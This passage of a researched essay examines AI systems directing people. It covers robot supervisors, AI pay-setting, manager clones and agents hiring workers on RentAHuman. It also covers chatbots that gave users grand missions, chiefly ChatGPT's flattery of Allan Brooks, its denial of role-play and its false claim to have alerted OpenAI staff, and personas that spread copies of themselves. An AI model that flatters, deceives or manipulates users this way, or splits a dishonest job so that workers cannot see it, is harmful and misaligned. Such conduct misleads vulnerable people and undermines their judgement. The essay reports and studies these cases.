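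This is encouraging, but people do not reliably refuse. Science in Poland describes a robot version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s obedience experiments, in which people believed they were giving electric shocks to a "student" who made mistakes. The new version, which stopped at the tenth button for ethical reasons, found that people will do harm when a robot tells them to. *I Know That Other Robot, You Can Turn Them Off* (Wright, Dang and Sebo, 2025) cites another experiment in which most people followed an android's instructions to do things like shred confidential documents or break into a stranger's computer. People in a laboratory may trust the researchers not to let anything terrible happen. People working under an AI supervisor in an ordinary company would not have that reassurance, although the supervisor would have the company's authority behind it.

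In Wright and colleagues' own experiment, 50 people built towers of cardboard blocks with two small robots, a "manager" that chose the towers and a "partner" that fetched the blocks. Every participant built the towers in the order the manager gave. The partner kept making mistakes, and the manager's instructions became harsher, ending with an order to switch the partner off.

The researchers told half of the participants that the robots had trained together as a team, and scripted the robots to chat about how much they liked working together. These participants were significantly less likely to obey the instructions that the robot in charge gave against the partner. Friendliness between a machine and the person it is addressing might well affect obedience too, perhaps in the opposite direction, but this experiment didn't test that.

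### Lower pay without complaint

A boss may also decide what people earn. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react when an AI does this, using a factory built inside the computer game Minecraft. The 382 workers already played the game, so they had some idea of how good they were at it. Each spent three ten-minute rounds trying to make an iron pickaxe while the manager's character watched.

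After each round, the manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced player, and the worker earned 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly. One group of workers had a human manager, who was an excellent player. A second group had an AI system that followed rules based on how quickly a worker progressed towards the pickaxe, and a third had an AI system that had learned from people's ratings of videos of the game. A fourth group had a human manager who saw the rule-based system's recommendation before deciding.

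| | Human | Human advised by AI | Rule-based AI | Video-trained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated beginner (0 cents) | 23% | 17% | 11% | 47% |
| Rated intermediate (20 cents) | 32% | 52% | 88% | 52% |
| Rated advanced (50 cents) | 46% | 31% | 1% | 1% |
| Average pay per round | 29 cents | 26 cents | 18 cents | 11 cents |
| Felt fairness, compared with human | – | No clear difference | No clear difference | Lower |
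| Motivation, compared with human | – | No clear difference | No clear difference | Lower |

The rule-based AI paid 40% less than the human managers, yet its workers considered their ratings about as fair, and their motivation did not clearly drop. Under a human manager, people thought a rating was fair if it was higher than the one they had given themselves and unfair if it was lower. This link was less than half as strong under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues think people take a low rating from a machine less personally because they don't see it as disrespect. They warn that this could allow "silent exploitation", since underpaying people normally risks making them angry.

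The table suggests another explanation for at least part of the result. The rule-based AI rated almost everyone as intermediate, so its workers were less than half as likely as those under a human manager to earn nothing in a round. It also didn't clearly rate people below their own assessment more often than human managers did. It saved money mainly by almost never awarding the top rate. Missing a bonus they weren't sure of probably bothers people less than getting a beginner's rating, which pays nothing. The video-trained AI rated people as beginners nearly half the time, and its workers' motivation fell.

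The players were mostly young men, the experiment lasted about 40 minutes, and the workers could not talk to each other. The lack of contact matters most. By their own assessments, the workers would have paid themselves about 28 cents a round, so 18 cents was well below what they thought they deserved. But no worker under the AI could discover that others were earning 29 cents for the same job, whereas in a real workplace somebody would eventually compare payslips.

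### Status and willingness to help

Even people who obey an AI manager may think less of the job. *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies on this question. In the first, 229 Americans with full-time jobs described their status at work, then imagined that an AI had replaced their human boss. They expected other people to respect them less under the AI. In the second, expecting lower status helped explain why people thought they would feel bad in remote jobs managed mostly by an algorithm.

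In the third and fourth studies, the researchers looked for the reason. People seem to assume that an algorithm can manage only simple work, so they conclude that anyone who works under one must have a simple job. They apply this reasoning to themselves too. For the fifth study, the researchers built a real manager from GPT-3, an early language model, which gave people instructions, feedback and money for a brainstorming task. People still inferred lower status, even though the task was creative and they saw the model managing it.

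If this explanation is right, the loss of status may shrink as people learn how much complex work current models can handle. But it might persist if people take an AI boss as a sign that the company did not think they were worth a human manager's time. Putting an AI in charge therefore makes it harder for staff to feel that their work matters, because a respected position is one of the things people get from a job.

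An AI manager may also affect how people treat their colleagues. In an account from the TUM School of Management (2024), Granulo and colleagues describe an experiment on prosocial motivation, the desire to do something for others. Participants read about a workplace where a human manager, working either alone or with an algorithm, either evaluated staff or planned and scheduled their work. Using an algorithm reduced prosocial motivation only when the manager evaluated staff.

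This distinction is useful for thinking about assistants. Suggesting what to do next is closer to planning, and the experiment gives no reason to think this makes people less helpful. An assistant that also grades the work each evening is evaluating, which could make people less helpful. Helping others is a large part of what makes work significant, so the grading could gradually weaken the sense of meaning that the suggestions created. But the participants only read about a workplace, and García-Ruiz and Rocchi (2025) point out in *Can Work Be Meaningful Under Algorithmic Management?* that the wider effect of such technology on meaningful work is still uncertain.

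### A copy of one's own manager

Some executives now have AI copies of themselves that imitate their voice and manner and can attend meetings or answer routine questions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, released an avatar as early as 2021. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, call these copies "manager clone agents" and asked 13 managers and 10 workers what they would accept from one. In six two-hour workshops, participants wrote short stories about workplaces with clones, then responded to each other's stories as if they worked there.

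Managers and workers were happy for a clone to approve invoices, expenses and leave, pass on announcements, and answer quick questions while the manager was travelling. Workers also liked that a clone would not lose its temper. One thought talking to it would feel more approachable than sending the boss a "cold email", and another planned to leave it talking in the background with his camera and microphone off.

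Workers were much less willing to give up time alone with their manager. They said that meeting a clone instead would make their work feel unimportant. A junior programmer explained that these meetings were her chance to make the good impression she would need for a promotion. Another worker insisted that a human review any decision to hire, fire or promote someone.

People disagreed about which tasks were routine. A company vice-president called onboarding sessions repetitive and a waste of time, and would have handed them over entirely to an AI. A worker with a year or two of experience said that new employees in particular needed a human.

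Participants thought that some of their trust in a manager would carry over to the manager's AI clone, but that this trust would be fragile. An ordinary scheduling program does not benefit from trust in a manager this way. However, the manager may never have approved what the clone tells people. Managers feared coming back to find that they were to blame for its mistakes, while workers feared being blamed for following its bad advice.

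Neither group thought workers could simply refuse. A manager and a worker both predicted companies would replace anyone who openly said no, and another worker thought refusing would work only where talent was scarce. So participants wanted safeguards, such as a protected right to ask for a human and a way to appeal through a union or another third party.

Most of the 23 participants had to imagine the technology, and people often get used to things they expected to resent. But if the participants are right about refusal, clones could spread through a company whose staff had never accepted them, and the number of people using a clone would be a poor measure of how many approve of it.

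### People whom AI agents already hire

At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent hired two people and directed their work. An AI system has no legal personality and can't be a party to an employment contract, so the legal employer has to be a person or a company. That employer must pay the wages and answer for any unlawful dismissal, even if it had no part in the agent's decision. Shop staff can see what they are selling and talk to customers and each other, which gives them some basis for judging whether the agent's instructions make sense.

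People who take errands through RentAHuman have much less information. The website, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents find, book and pay people. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 204 came through the ordinary website and 99 through channels intended for software.

An AI did not necessarily think of those 99 tasks, because a person can write a script that posts tasks automatically. An AI agent can also use the ordinary website. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names including "Claude", which suggests automation but doesn't show who set the goal. Some tasks were odd. One was to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another, with the explanation "I need a body," offered $90 for the design of a robot's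 outer shell.

The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks but had very little work for them. The 303 tasks had places for 12,049 people, because some were open to hundreds of workers at once, and they received at least 29,953 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar report that 0.8% of the places were filled, but they also mention 295 filled places, which would be 2.4%. Even on the higher count, the site had more than 1,800 registered workers for every filled place.

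Some people may have worked without being paid. One of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 tasks the site listed as completed, 35 showed no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters often let applicants do the work and then close the task. But some posters may have closed tasks they no longer wanted, and a single trial can't show how common this practice is.

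The researchers also found six kinds of abuse:

- Account fraud: creating batches of accounts for somebody else to use (8 tasks).
- Impersonation: posing as another person at work or in job interviews (4).
- Information gathering: checking facts about places, organisations or people for an unknown purpose (12).
- Social media manipulation: following or commenting for money (5).
- Login checks: helping somebody get past a security code (1).
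- Referral fraud: signing up for financial services so that somebody else collects a reward (5).

This problem existed before AIs began hiring people. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, and some of the worst tasks on RentAHuman came through the ordinary website. The new problem is that workers can't tell whether a person or an AI is employing them. RentAHuman's data listed the poster as "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through the software channels. The RentAHuman figures cover only the site's first two weeks, and the site may have changed since.

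### How splitting a job hides its purpose

A person who accepts one task sees only the instructions for that task, so splitting a dishonest job into several tasks can make almost every step look honest.

Suppose an AI agent is trying to get good reviews for a restaurant that has had no customers yet. It pays one person to photograph a plate of pasta, a second to write a hundred words about a pleasant evening out, and a third to post the text and picture from their own account. The photographer and the writer have no reason to object. The third person might be suspicious, but could easily believe that the writer had eaten there. Together they have published a fake review, although none of them meant to deceive anyone.

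Companies have always divided up work, usually for good reasons, and human fraudsters can do the same to hide a purpose. But a human organiser knows the whole plan, and may have colleagues who could object to it or report it. If an AI agent organises the work, its owner may have typed only "get us some good reviews" and never checked how the agent got them. In that case, no human knows the whole plan. Mehta and Deshkumar similarly observe that the agent writes the task, picks the worker and uses the result, while nobody oversees the overall aim.

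Splitting a job also removes much of the protection that Lanz and colleagues' results seem to offer. People may be less willing to follow an unethical instruction from an AI, but this helps only if they can tell that the instruction is unethical and that it comes from an AI. The photographer in the example can't tell that the instruction is unethical, and a label that calls every poster human hides that it comes from an AI.

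In Hackman and Oldham's terms, photographing one plate of pasta has very low task identity, since the worker never sees the finished product. This should make the task feel less meaningful, but an agent could compensate by telling the worker that the picture will help a struggling family business. Someone who sees only one piece of a job can't check such a story, just as the workers who labelled supposed tumour cells couldn't check theirs.

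### Trusting an assistant one has chosen

In most of these experiments, people had never used the machine before and had not chosen it, and its role was one that invites resentment. Several of the reasons for reluctance may not apply to someone who has used the same assistant for a year.

Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment in which 32 people could accept help from a Pepper robot. The robot was in charge of the experiment for some of them and assisted a human experimenter for others. People trusted its help more when it was the assistant. The sample was small, but the result suggests that an AI system may have more influence when it has no formal authority.

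The loss of status that Jago and colleagues found also comes from having an algorithm above you. The user whose chatbot proposed a novel can truthfully tell friends that they are writing a novel with some help. They probably see themselves as in charge, even if the chatbot chose the project, wrote the outline and decides what they work on each evening.

If Lanz and colleagues are right that people disobey an AI supervisor partly because they don't think it has much of a mind, people who talk to a companion chatbot every day and think of it as someone who understands them may be more inclined to obey. Some users come to treat a chatbot as an authority, but no experiment described here included people with that kind of attachment.

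However, people who choose an assistant have some advantages over the participants in these experiments. They have seen it make mistakes, they usually have their own purpose, and they can close the app without a researcher watching. A year of good advice is also a sensible reason to trust an adviser, so greater trust isn't necessarily a sign of undue influence.

Experience probably protects people only if they continue to make decisions themselves. A designer in the manager clone workshops distinguished between giving people feedback and "spoon-feeding" them, which she thought would make them dependent on always having someone to consult. A user who has asked an assistant about every decision for a year may have plenty of experience with it but little recent practice deciding without it.

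## When a chatbot gives its user a mission

A mission is a project of supposedly great importance that a chatbot proposes to its user or inflates in conversation. Some users have spent weeks or months on one, and a few have spent thousands of dollars or ended up in hospital. Most of the people in the best-documented cases did not ask for a mission. They arrived at one gradually, roughly as follows:

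1. An ordinary request: the user asks about a recipe, an email or a fact, gets useful answers, and comes to trust the chatbot.
2. Praise: the user makes an idle remark about something bigger, and the chatbot calls it brilliant.
3. A claim of great significance: the chatbot tells the user that the idea could change science, or that they are one of very few people who can see it.
4. A project: the chatbot offers to turn the idea into a theory, a manifesto or an invention.
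5. Tasks in the outside world: the user writes to experts, applies for a patent or buys equipment.
6. Growing investment: the user has put in so much time, money and reputation that it becomes painful to consider that the idea might be wrong.

The order varies, and not everyone goes through every step. In Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, a former patient describes a similar sequence, in which the chatbot earns trust by helping with mundane things, then upends the user's view of the world, and finally convinces them that they are special.

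The user whose chatbot proposed a novel has been through the first, second and fourth steps but not the third, so they can drop the novel and disappoint only themselves. Someone who believes that the world's security depends on their project has a moral reason to continue, so a mission has much more influence over a person than a hobby does.

### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a recruiter and single father of three in Cobourg, near Toronto, had used ChatGPT for a few years for things like work emails and recipes. On 6 May 2025 he watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, and that night he asked the chatbot about it. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes what happened next.

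Brooks said that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and the chatbot called this incredibly insightful. He wondered whether numbers might change over time. Only 36 messages after his first question, the chatbot told him that he had "pierced the veil" and was saying what leading physicists were only starting to whisper. When he objected that he had never finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends for an outside opinion. They knew no more about the subject than he did, and their enthusiasm encouraged him.

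The chatbot soon suggested that he test the theory on the knapsack problem, a famous puzzle about which items to pack when each has a weight and a value and the bag has a weight limit. It guided him step by step through running code he did not understand. By 8 May it was telling him the theory was worth patenting, and he paid for a subscription because it said the next application, cryptography, would need more computing power.

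The chatbot then told Brooks that the two of them had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments, and urged him to warn the authorities. On 15 May, nine days after the question about pi, he contacted the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other institutions, and sent them reports the chatbot had written. At its suggestion, he also called himself an "independent cryptography researcher" on LinkedIn so that people would take him seriously.

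Only one expert replied to Brooks, sent him some puzzles to solve, and then stopped writing. The chatbot told him that a security agency was now probably watching him, and he began looking through the curtains for a black van before he went out. He was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT and hardly eating. His work and his time with his sons suffered. When his older brother told him to snap out of it, the chatbot argued at length that his brother was mistaken and offered to write a toned-down version of the story for him.

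Brooks had doubts throughout. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of the *New York Times* article that made the case public, reports that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times in 300 hours of conversation over 21 days (Milton counts 19). On 13 May he asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-playing loop, which was close to the truth. It denied this and treated his doubt as a reason to do more work, adding, "Let's make it undeniable."

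Google's chatbot, Gemini, finally convinced Brooks that his discovery was not real, but only when he asked a second time. The first time, he described the theory and Gemini replied that if it were viable, he would be a genius on an almost unprecedented level. That conditional statement was true, but he took it as support. By 24 May he had also contacted dozens of researchers about a supposed message from aliens, and not even the junior ones had answered. He realised that his earlier questions had been leading, so this time he described the discovery as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. For half an hour Brooks pasted each chatbot's replies into the other, until ChatGPT said that none of it was real.

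The *Times* article, in an extract reprinted by Longreads, attributes Gemini's success to receiving the whole fantastical story in one message instead of helping to build it piece by piece. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the story was presumably also new to Gemini the first time. The more neutral question probably mattered too.

Brooks told the chatbot that while playing with his children he had felt "the weight of HUMANITY on my shoulders". This suggests that by the end he was working more from duty than from pleasure in the discovery. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that he had suicidal thoughts afterwards and is now in therapy. He says he had no earlier mental health problems. In November 2025 he sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, alleging that the company designed it to be addictive, deceptive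 and sycophantic, meaning it flatters users and agrees with them too readily.

### Why asking again did not help

A reality check is useful only if the answer would be different when the idea is wrong. This chatbot agreed with nearly everything, so Brooks could ask for one 50 times and still be fooled. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the full transcript, which runs to more than a million words according to Fortune (2025). He applied OpenAI's own safety tools to one conversation of over 200 messages. Milton reports that the chatbot agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him for being unique in 91%.

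Suppose one in a thousand amateur theories like this one is sound. Approval from a mathematician who approves 90% of sound theories and 5% of unsound ones would raise the chance that the theory is sound to about 1.8%. Approval from a chatbot that approves every theory would leave the chance at one in a thousand, however often the user asks.

The user may mistake the chatbot's repeated reassurances for independent opinions. Suppose they treat each one as weak evidence, twice as likely if the theory is sound as if it isn't. Each reassurance then doubles the odds they give the theory. If they started with odds of about 1 to 1,000, ten reassurances would multiply those odds by 1,024 and make the theory seem about as likely to be true as false. Twenty would make it seem almost certain. The user's sensible habit of checking before believing something would have strengthened a false belief.

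The chatbot made false claims about itself as well as about mathematics. During their final argument, it told Brooks that it had reported his case to a human team at OpenAI. Adler knew it could not do this, and OpenAI confirmed he was right.

### How other missions ended

Brooks and others founded a support group, the Human Line, which has around 200 members, including relatives of people who went through something similar. Journalists have found several other cases through the group. The table lists Brooks's mission and those of three other members, based on accounts from Milton and Michigan Public.

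| | Mission | Some of the costs | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Brooks | Developing a new mathematics and warning the world about its dangers | About three weeks, strain at work and at home | A neutral question to a different chatbot |
| "James", New York State | Secretly freeing a supposedly sentient ChatGPT from OpenAI | $900 for a computer | Reading about Brooks in the newspaper |
| Joe Alary, Etobicoke | Building an operating system that cares for its owner, and a unified theory of physics | Five months, over $25,000 and a stay in a psychiatric ward | Programmers he hired found that his files contained nothing useful |
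| Tom Millar, Sudbury | Explaining the Big Bang and linking his trauma to quantum science | A stay in a psychiatric ward and his marriage | He saw that it was nonsense after his wife left |

In each case, the mission ended after something happened outside the conversation. Alary had saved over the same file day after day without noticing, and human experts helped him only because he had got as far as paying them. James had told his friends he was excited about an AI project, but they did not know how far it had gone. They were sympathetic immediately when he sent them the article about Brooks, so they might well have helped earlier if he had told them more.

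These people gave up their missions and agreed to talk to reporters. We can't tell from their accounts how many other users start a similar mission and lose interest after a day, or how many are still on one.

### What the logs of 19 users contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of such conversations. It covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers defined 28 features that a message might have, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model check every message for them.

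The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP" (intellectual property). Nine of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine discussed AI sentience. The researchers noted only two users who felt a need to report discoveries to authorities. So most of these users had grand ideas but didn't go as far as Brooks in acting on them.

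The 37.5% is probably too high. To test the language model, people labeled 20 messages for each feature. The model flagged 13 of the 20 for grand significance, but a majority of the human raters agreed on only four of those. If that ratio held throughout, the true figure would be about 12%. Twenty messages are far too few for a reliable correction, and the raters often disagreed about what counts as grand significance. Even at 12%, about one reply in eight would have contained something of the kind.

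Moore and colleagues also estimated how many more messages a conversation would contain after a message with a given feature, compared with a message without it. They adjusted for how far the conversation had already got. Grand significance was one of the seven features most strongly associated with a longer remaining conversation. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long.

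This does not show that grand claims keep people talking. A user already absorbed in an idea will write more, and will also write messages that draw grand replies. Some topics, such as the nature of consciousness, may lead to both long conversations and grand language. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's replies at random, which would be hard to do ethically with people at risk of delusions.

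The choice of participants limits the study further. All 19 reported harm, many came from the Human Line, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots just as much without harm, so we don't know whether chatbots praised those people any less. Brooks also helped the researchers find participants, and his own conversations may be among the 19, so his case and this study may not be independent evidence.

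### Prompts, forums and manifestos

Some missions consist of work on behalf of the chatbot itself. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes a pattern among Reddit users whose chatbots had taken on a persona, a character with its own name and manner. By these users' accounts, their AI typically "awakened" in April 2025. In about May they introduced it on Reddit with long texts that it had written, and by about June they were working on a project with it. The projects took five main forms:

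- Seeds: prompts that other people can paste into a chatbot to produce a similar persona.
- Spores: files that describe one particular persona so that it can reappear in a new conversation or on another company's model.
- Forums: new Reddit communities, chat servers and websites where people share these texts.
- Manifestos: long treatises about spirals, recursion and consciousness, some of them meant to end up in the training data of future models.
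- Advocacy: campaigns for the rights of AI systems.

Lopez thinks that most of these users would not otherwise have started such a project. The interests they had posted about before faded away, and some eventually posted almost nothing that they had written themselves. Lopez calls most of the cases parasitic because the persona reinforces the user's false beliefs while the user spreads more personas. The word does not imply a plan, since parasites in nature have none. (Many users also felt that they had to keep their persona alive, which is one of the things that make it hard to stop.)

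Lopez found the cases by going through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand, along with a few other websites. This method finds people who post a lot in public, so it misses anyone who worked on a private project or tried one of the prompts and got bored. Lopez also found few full transcripts, which limits what the cases can show about how the episodes began. In those few, the user had often started by pasting in a seed, so some people had asked for the awakened AI they got. Lopez says that many cases are rather benign and that psychosis is the exception.

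A commenter on Lopez's essay objected that it examines the texts closely but hardly discusses what the people who post them believe. The commenter compared this to describing Christianity as a text that copies itself through its readers, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Someone who sincerely believes that a sentient being is in trouble, and posts strange messages because it might help, is behaving much as a kind person would, but is mistaken about the facts. Other users may have no false belief, because they are playing a game or enjoying shared fiction. A manifesto on Reddit looks the same whether or not the person who posted it believes it.

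Lopez replied that psychoanalysing strangers in public had seemed wrong, but that most of these users appear to take the ideas at least somewhat seriously. Lopez thinks they act partly from altruism and partly from an inflated sense of their own importance that the chatbot created. Another commenter thought it more likely that the chatbot had reinforced a self-importance they already had. Reddit posts can't show which explanation is right. The essay is good evidence that chatbots have led people to do this kind of work, but weak evidence about how many of them were deceived.

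### Three ways to lose one's own judgement

To decide whether a mission harms someone, it helps to have a definition that does not depend on whether the person is enjoying it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide one. They use the term situational disempowerment for three problems, each of which can be more or less severe:

1. The person has a false picture of the world.
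2. The person makes inauthentic value judgements, meaning ones that don't reflect what they really value.
3. The person acts in ways that conflict with their own values.

One example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking economic growth above nature when that isn't what they think. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

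Brooks fits the first part of the definition best. He wrote to the security agencies to protect people, which he sincerely cared about, so the action suited his values and only the belief behind it was false. If the chatbot had asked whether he truly wanted to do this, he would have said yes and meant it. The third part of the definition fits the hours he took from his sons.

Asking for advice, or even obeying it, is not disempowering by this definition. Losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigation device is not disempowered.

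### Potential harm and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, then looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in one week of December 2025. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe".

A transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Doctors have the potential to disempower their patients because they control the treatment and much of what patients know about it, but most doctors do not use this power against patients. The researchers rated the potential for reality distortion as severe if the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information, whether or not the user believed it. They counted harm as actual only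 if the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user saying that they had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the chatbot had written.

| Share of conversations | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

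Severe potential for distorted beliefs therefore occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. The two columns are separate counts, because some cases of actual harm had only moderate potential. Sharma and colleagues consider the figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, since someone who acts on bad advice may never return to say so. The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

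At 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would mean 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Only some of these would involve missions. The beliefs most often at stake were about what other people thought or felt, as when someone asks whether a former partner still loves them. Some conversations resembled Brooks's, with a chatbot writing "CONFIRMED" in reply to users who said they were prophets or chosen ones. Moderate or severe potential for harm was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and was below 1% in software development.

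### Users who put the chatbot in charge

Some users in the same study treated Claude as an authority over them. They most often cast it as an expert or mentor, but others called it "Master" or "daddy", asked permission for everyday decisions, and said it knew better than they did. Severe cases were rare. But among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common where users treated Claude as an authority or were emotionally attached to it. Of the four factors the researchers examined, these two had the strongest links to actual harm.

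Unlike the people in the experiments who resented or ignored an AI manager, these users gave Claude authority themselves, often while dealing with a difficult decision. Some of the submission was probably role-play. The classifier also flagged conversations in which the user was the master and the chatbot the servant, so some of its flags were wrong.

People often liked the conversations that put them at risk. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations with signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief also scored above average, while those with signs of distorted actions or value judgements scored well below. The difference makes sense, because people who have come to believe something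 false don't know that anything went wrong, unlike people who regret a message they sent.

Users choose which conversations to rate, and the researchers could not see how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, the result suggests that training a chatbot only to win approval could make it more likely to give users missions. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, with 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not make such replies much more or less common.

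### Vulnerable people and agreeable models

Researchers disagree about how much of this is illness. Columbia researchers interviewed by Columbia Magazine have no reason to think that using a chatbot can cause psychosis by itself, and suspect that the people affected were already close to serious mental illness. That may be true of some, such as Millar, who had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. But Brooks had no such history, and a vulnerability discovered only after a breakdown can explain almost any case.

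Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that people in one set of cases had clearly delusional beliefs but not the hallucinations or disordered thoughts usually seen in more chronic psychotic disorders. Stevie Chancellor, who worked on the study of 19 users, told the magazine that AI can start the downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

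OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. The similarity to the 0.076% figure for Claude is a coincidence, because that figure is a share of conversations, not people. OpenAI's estimate doesn't show how many of these people became ill because of ChatGPT, since psychosis and mania were common enough before chatbots existed.

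Most of the known cases involve one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. In Moore and colleagues' study, it accounts for 81% of the messages whose model is known, though the model is unknown for nearly half of the users. Lopez traced the vast majority of awakened personas to it and found almost none before January 2025. Two changes that spring may have contributed. In April, ChatGPT began to remember users' earlier conversations, which let it tailor its praise to them. Later that month, OpenAI released an update that made the model so flattering that the company soon withdrew it. Brooks's conversation about pi began about a week after the withdrawal, so that update alone can't explain his case. Lopez suspects an update from late March, because the number of personas rose sharply soon after it.

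Members of the Human Line have also reported disturbing conversations with Gemini and Claude, and Lopez found one case that seemed to involve only the Chinese model DeepSeek. GPT-4o was so popular that it would have produced many of the cases even if it had been no worse than other models.

Some later models do better. OpenAI designed GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic, and says that further changes cut unsuitable responses to users in distress by 65 to 80%. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusional content in their GPT-5 conversations, but had too few to compare the models properly. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested chatbots more directly by having several talk to a simulated user with delusions. *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, published by 404 Media, reports that Grok and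 Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did not. Gemini had earlier helped Brooks out of his delusion, which suggests that a chatbot that answers one neutral question sensibly may still go along with a user who brings it a delusion.

Tests with simulated users can't show how a model will affect a real person over three weeks, because a simulated user doesn't get tired, fall in love or lose a job. Most of what we know about the missions chatbots give real people still comes from users of GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024.

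### Purpose that people were looking for

The psychiatrist Thomas Pollak has suggested that these episodes offer people a rare sense of purposeful discovery. This helps explain why sensible people find them so attractive. Few adults ever feel that they are finding out something new that matters to everyone, and a chatbot can give that feeling to someone with no training. James told Michigan Public that when he thought he was talking to a digital god, "I got dopamine from every prompt." Another founder of the Human Line, whose marriage ended after his wife began communicating with spirits through ChatGPT, said that people in these episodes feel important and intimately heard. This pained him because he wondered whether he had failed to make her feel that way.

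The wish for purpose is healthy, and chatbots can help people pursue goals they have chosen themselves. The best evidence for this comes from trials of AI coaching. *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (2022), by Nicky Terblanche and colleagues, compares two ten-month randomised trials, one with human coaches and one with a chatbot coach. In both, people with a coach made significantly more progress towards their goals than the control groups, and by the end the chatbot had been as effective as the human coaches. The comparison between chatbot and human coaches is weaker than the comparisons with the control groups, because the two kinds of coach were tested in separate trials. The chatbot predates ChatGPT and was far less able to improvise than the one Brooks used, which may have made it safer.

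Some evidence also comes from therapy. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a generative AI therapy chatbot. Their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are getting no treatment.

In the coaching trials, people knew what they were trying to achieve and could tell whether they were getting closer. Brooks began with a question about pi, and the chatbot supplied the goal, the method and all the evidence of progress. The would-be novelist's case falls between these two. The chatbot suggested the novel, but the user can decide they really want to write one, and can show a chapter to a friend who reads a lot.

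Brooks still wanted a purpose after his mission collapsed. He spent more and more time answering frantic messages from people going through the same thing, and at the end of 2025 he left his recruiting job to work for the Human Line full time. The work is paid, and the people he works with can disagree with him. James, who now helps moderate the group, says he missed this when talking to ChatGPT.

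## What makes it hard to stop

People often stay with work because it gives them a purpose, and usually that is a good reason. Staying becomes a problem when something other than the work's value holds them, and they would leave if they looked at it afresh. Most of the evidence on purpose and staying comes from human employers. They have an interest in meaningful work because it can let them pay less and may save them the cost of replacing people.

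### Intending to stay and staying

Surveys consistently find that people who see their work as meaningful are less likely to intend to leave it. *Outcomes of Meaningful Work* (Allan, Batz-Barbarich and colleagues, 2019) pooled 44 articles covering 23,144 people. Meaningful work correlated at −0.49 with intending to withdraw from the job, and at 0.70 or more with engagement, commitment and job satisfaction. *Meaningful Work, Happiness at Work, and Turnover Intentions* (Charles-Leija, Castro and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern among 937 professionals in Mexico.

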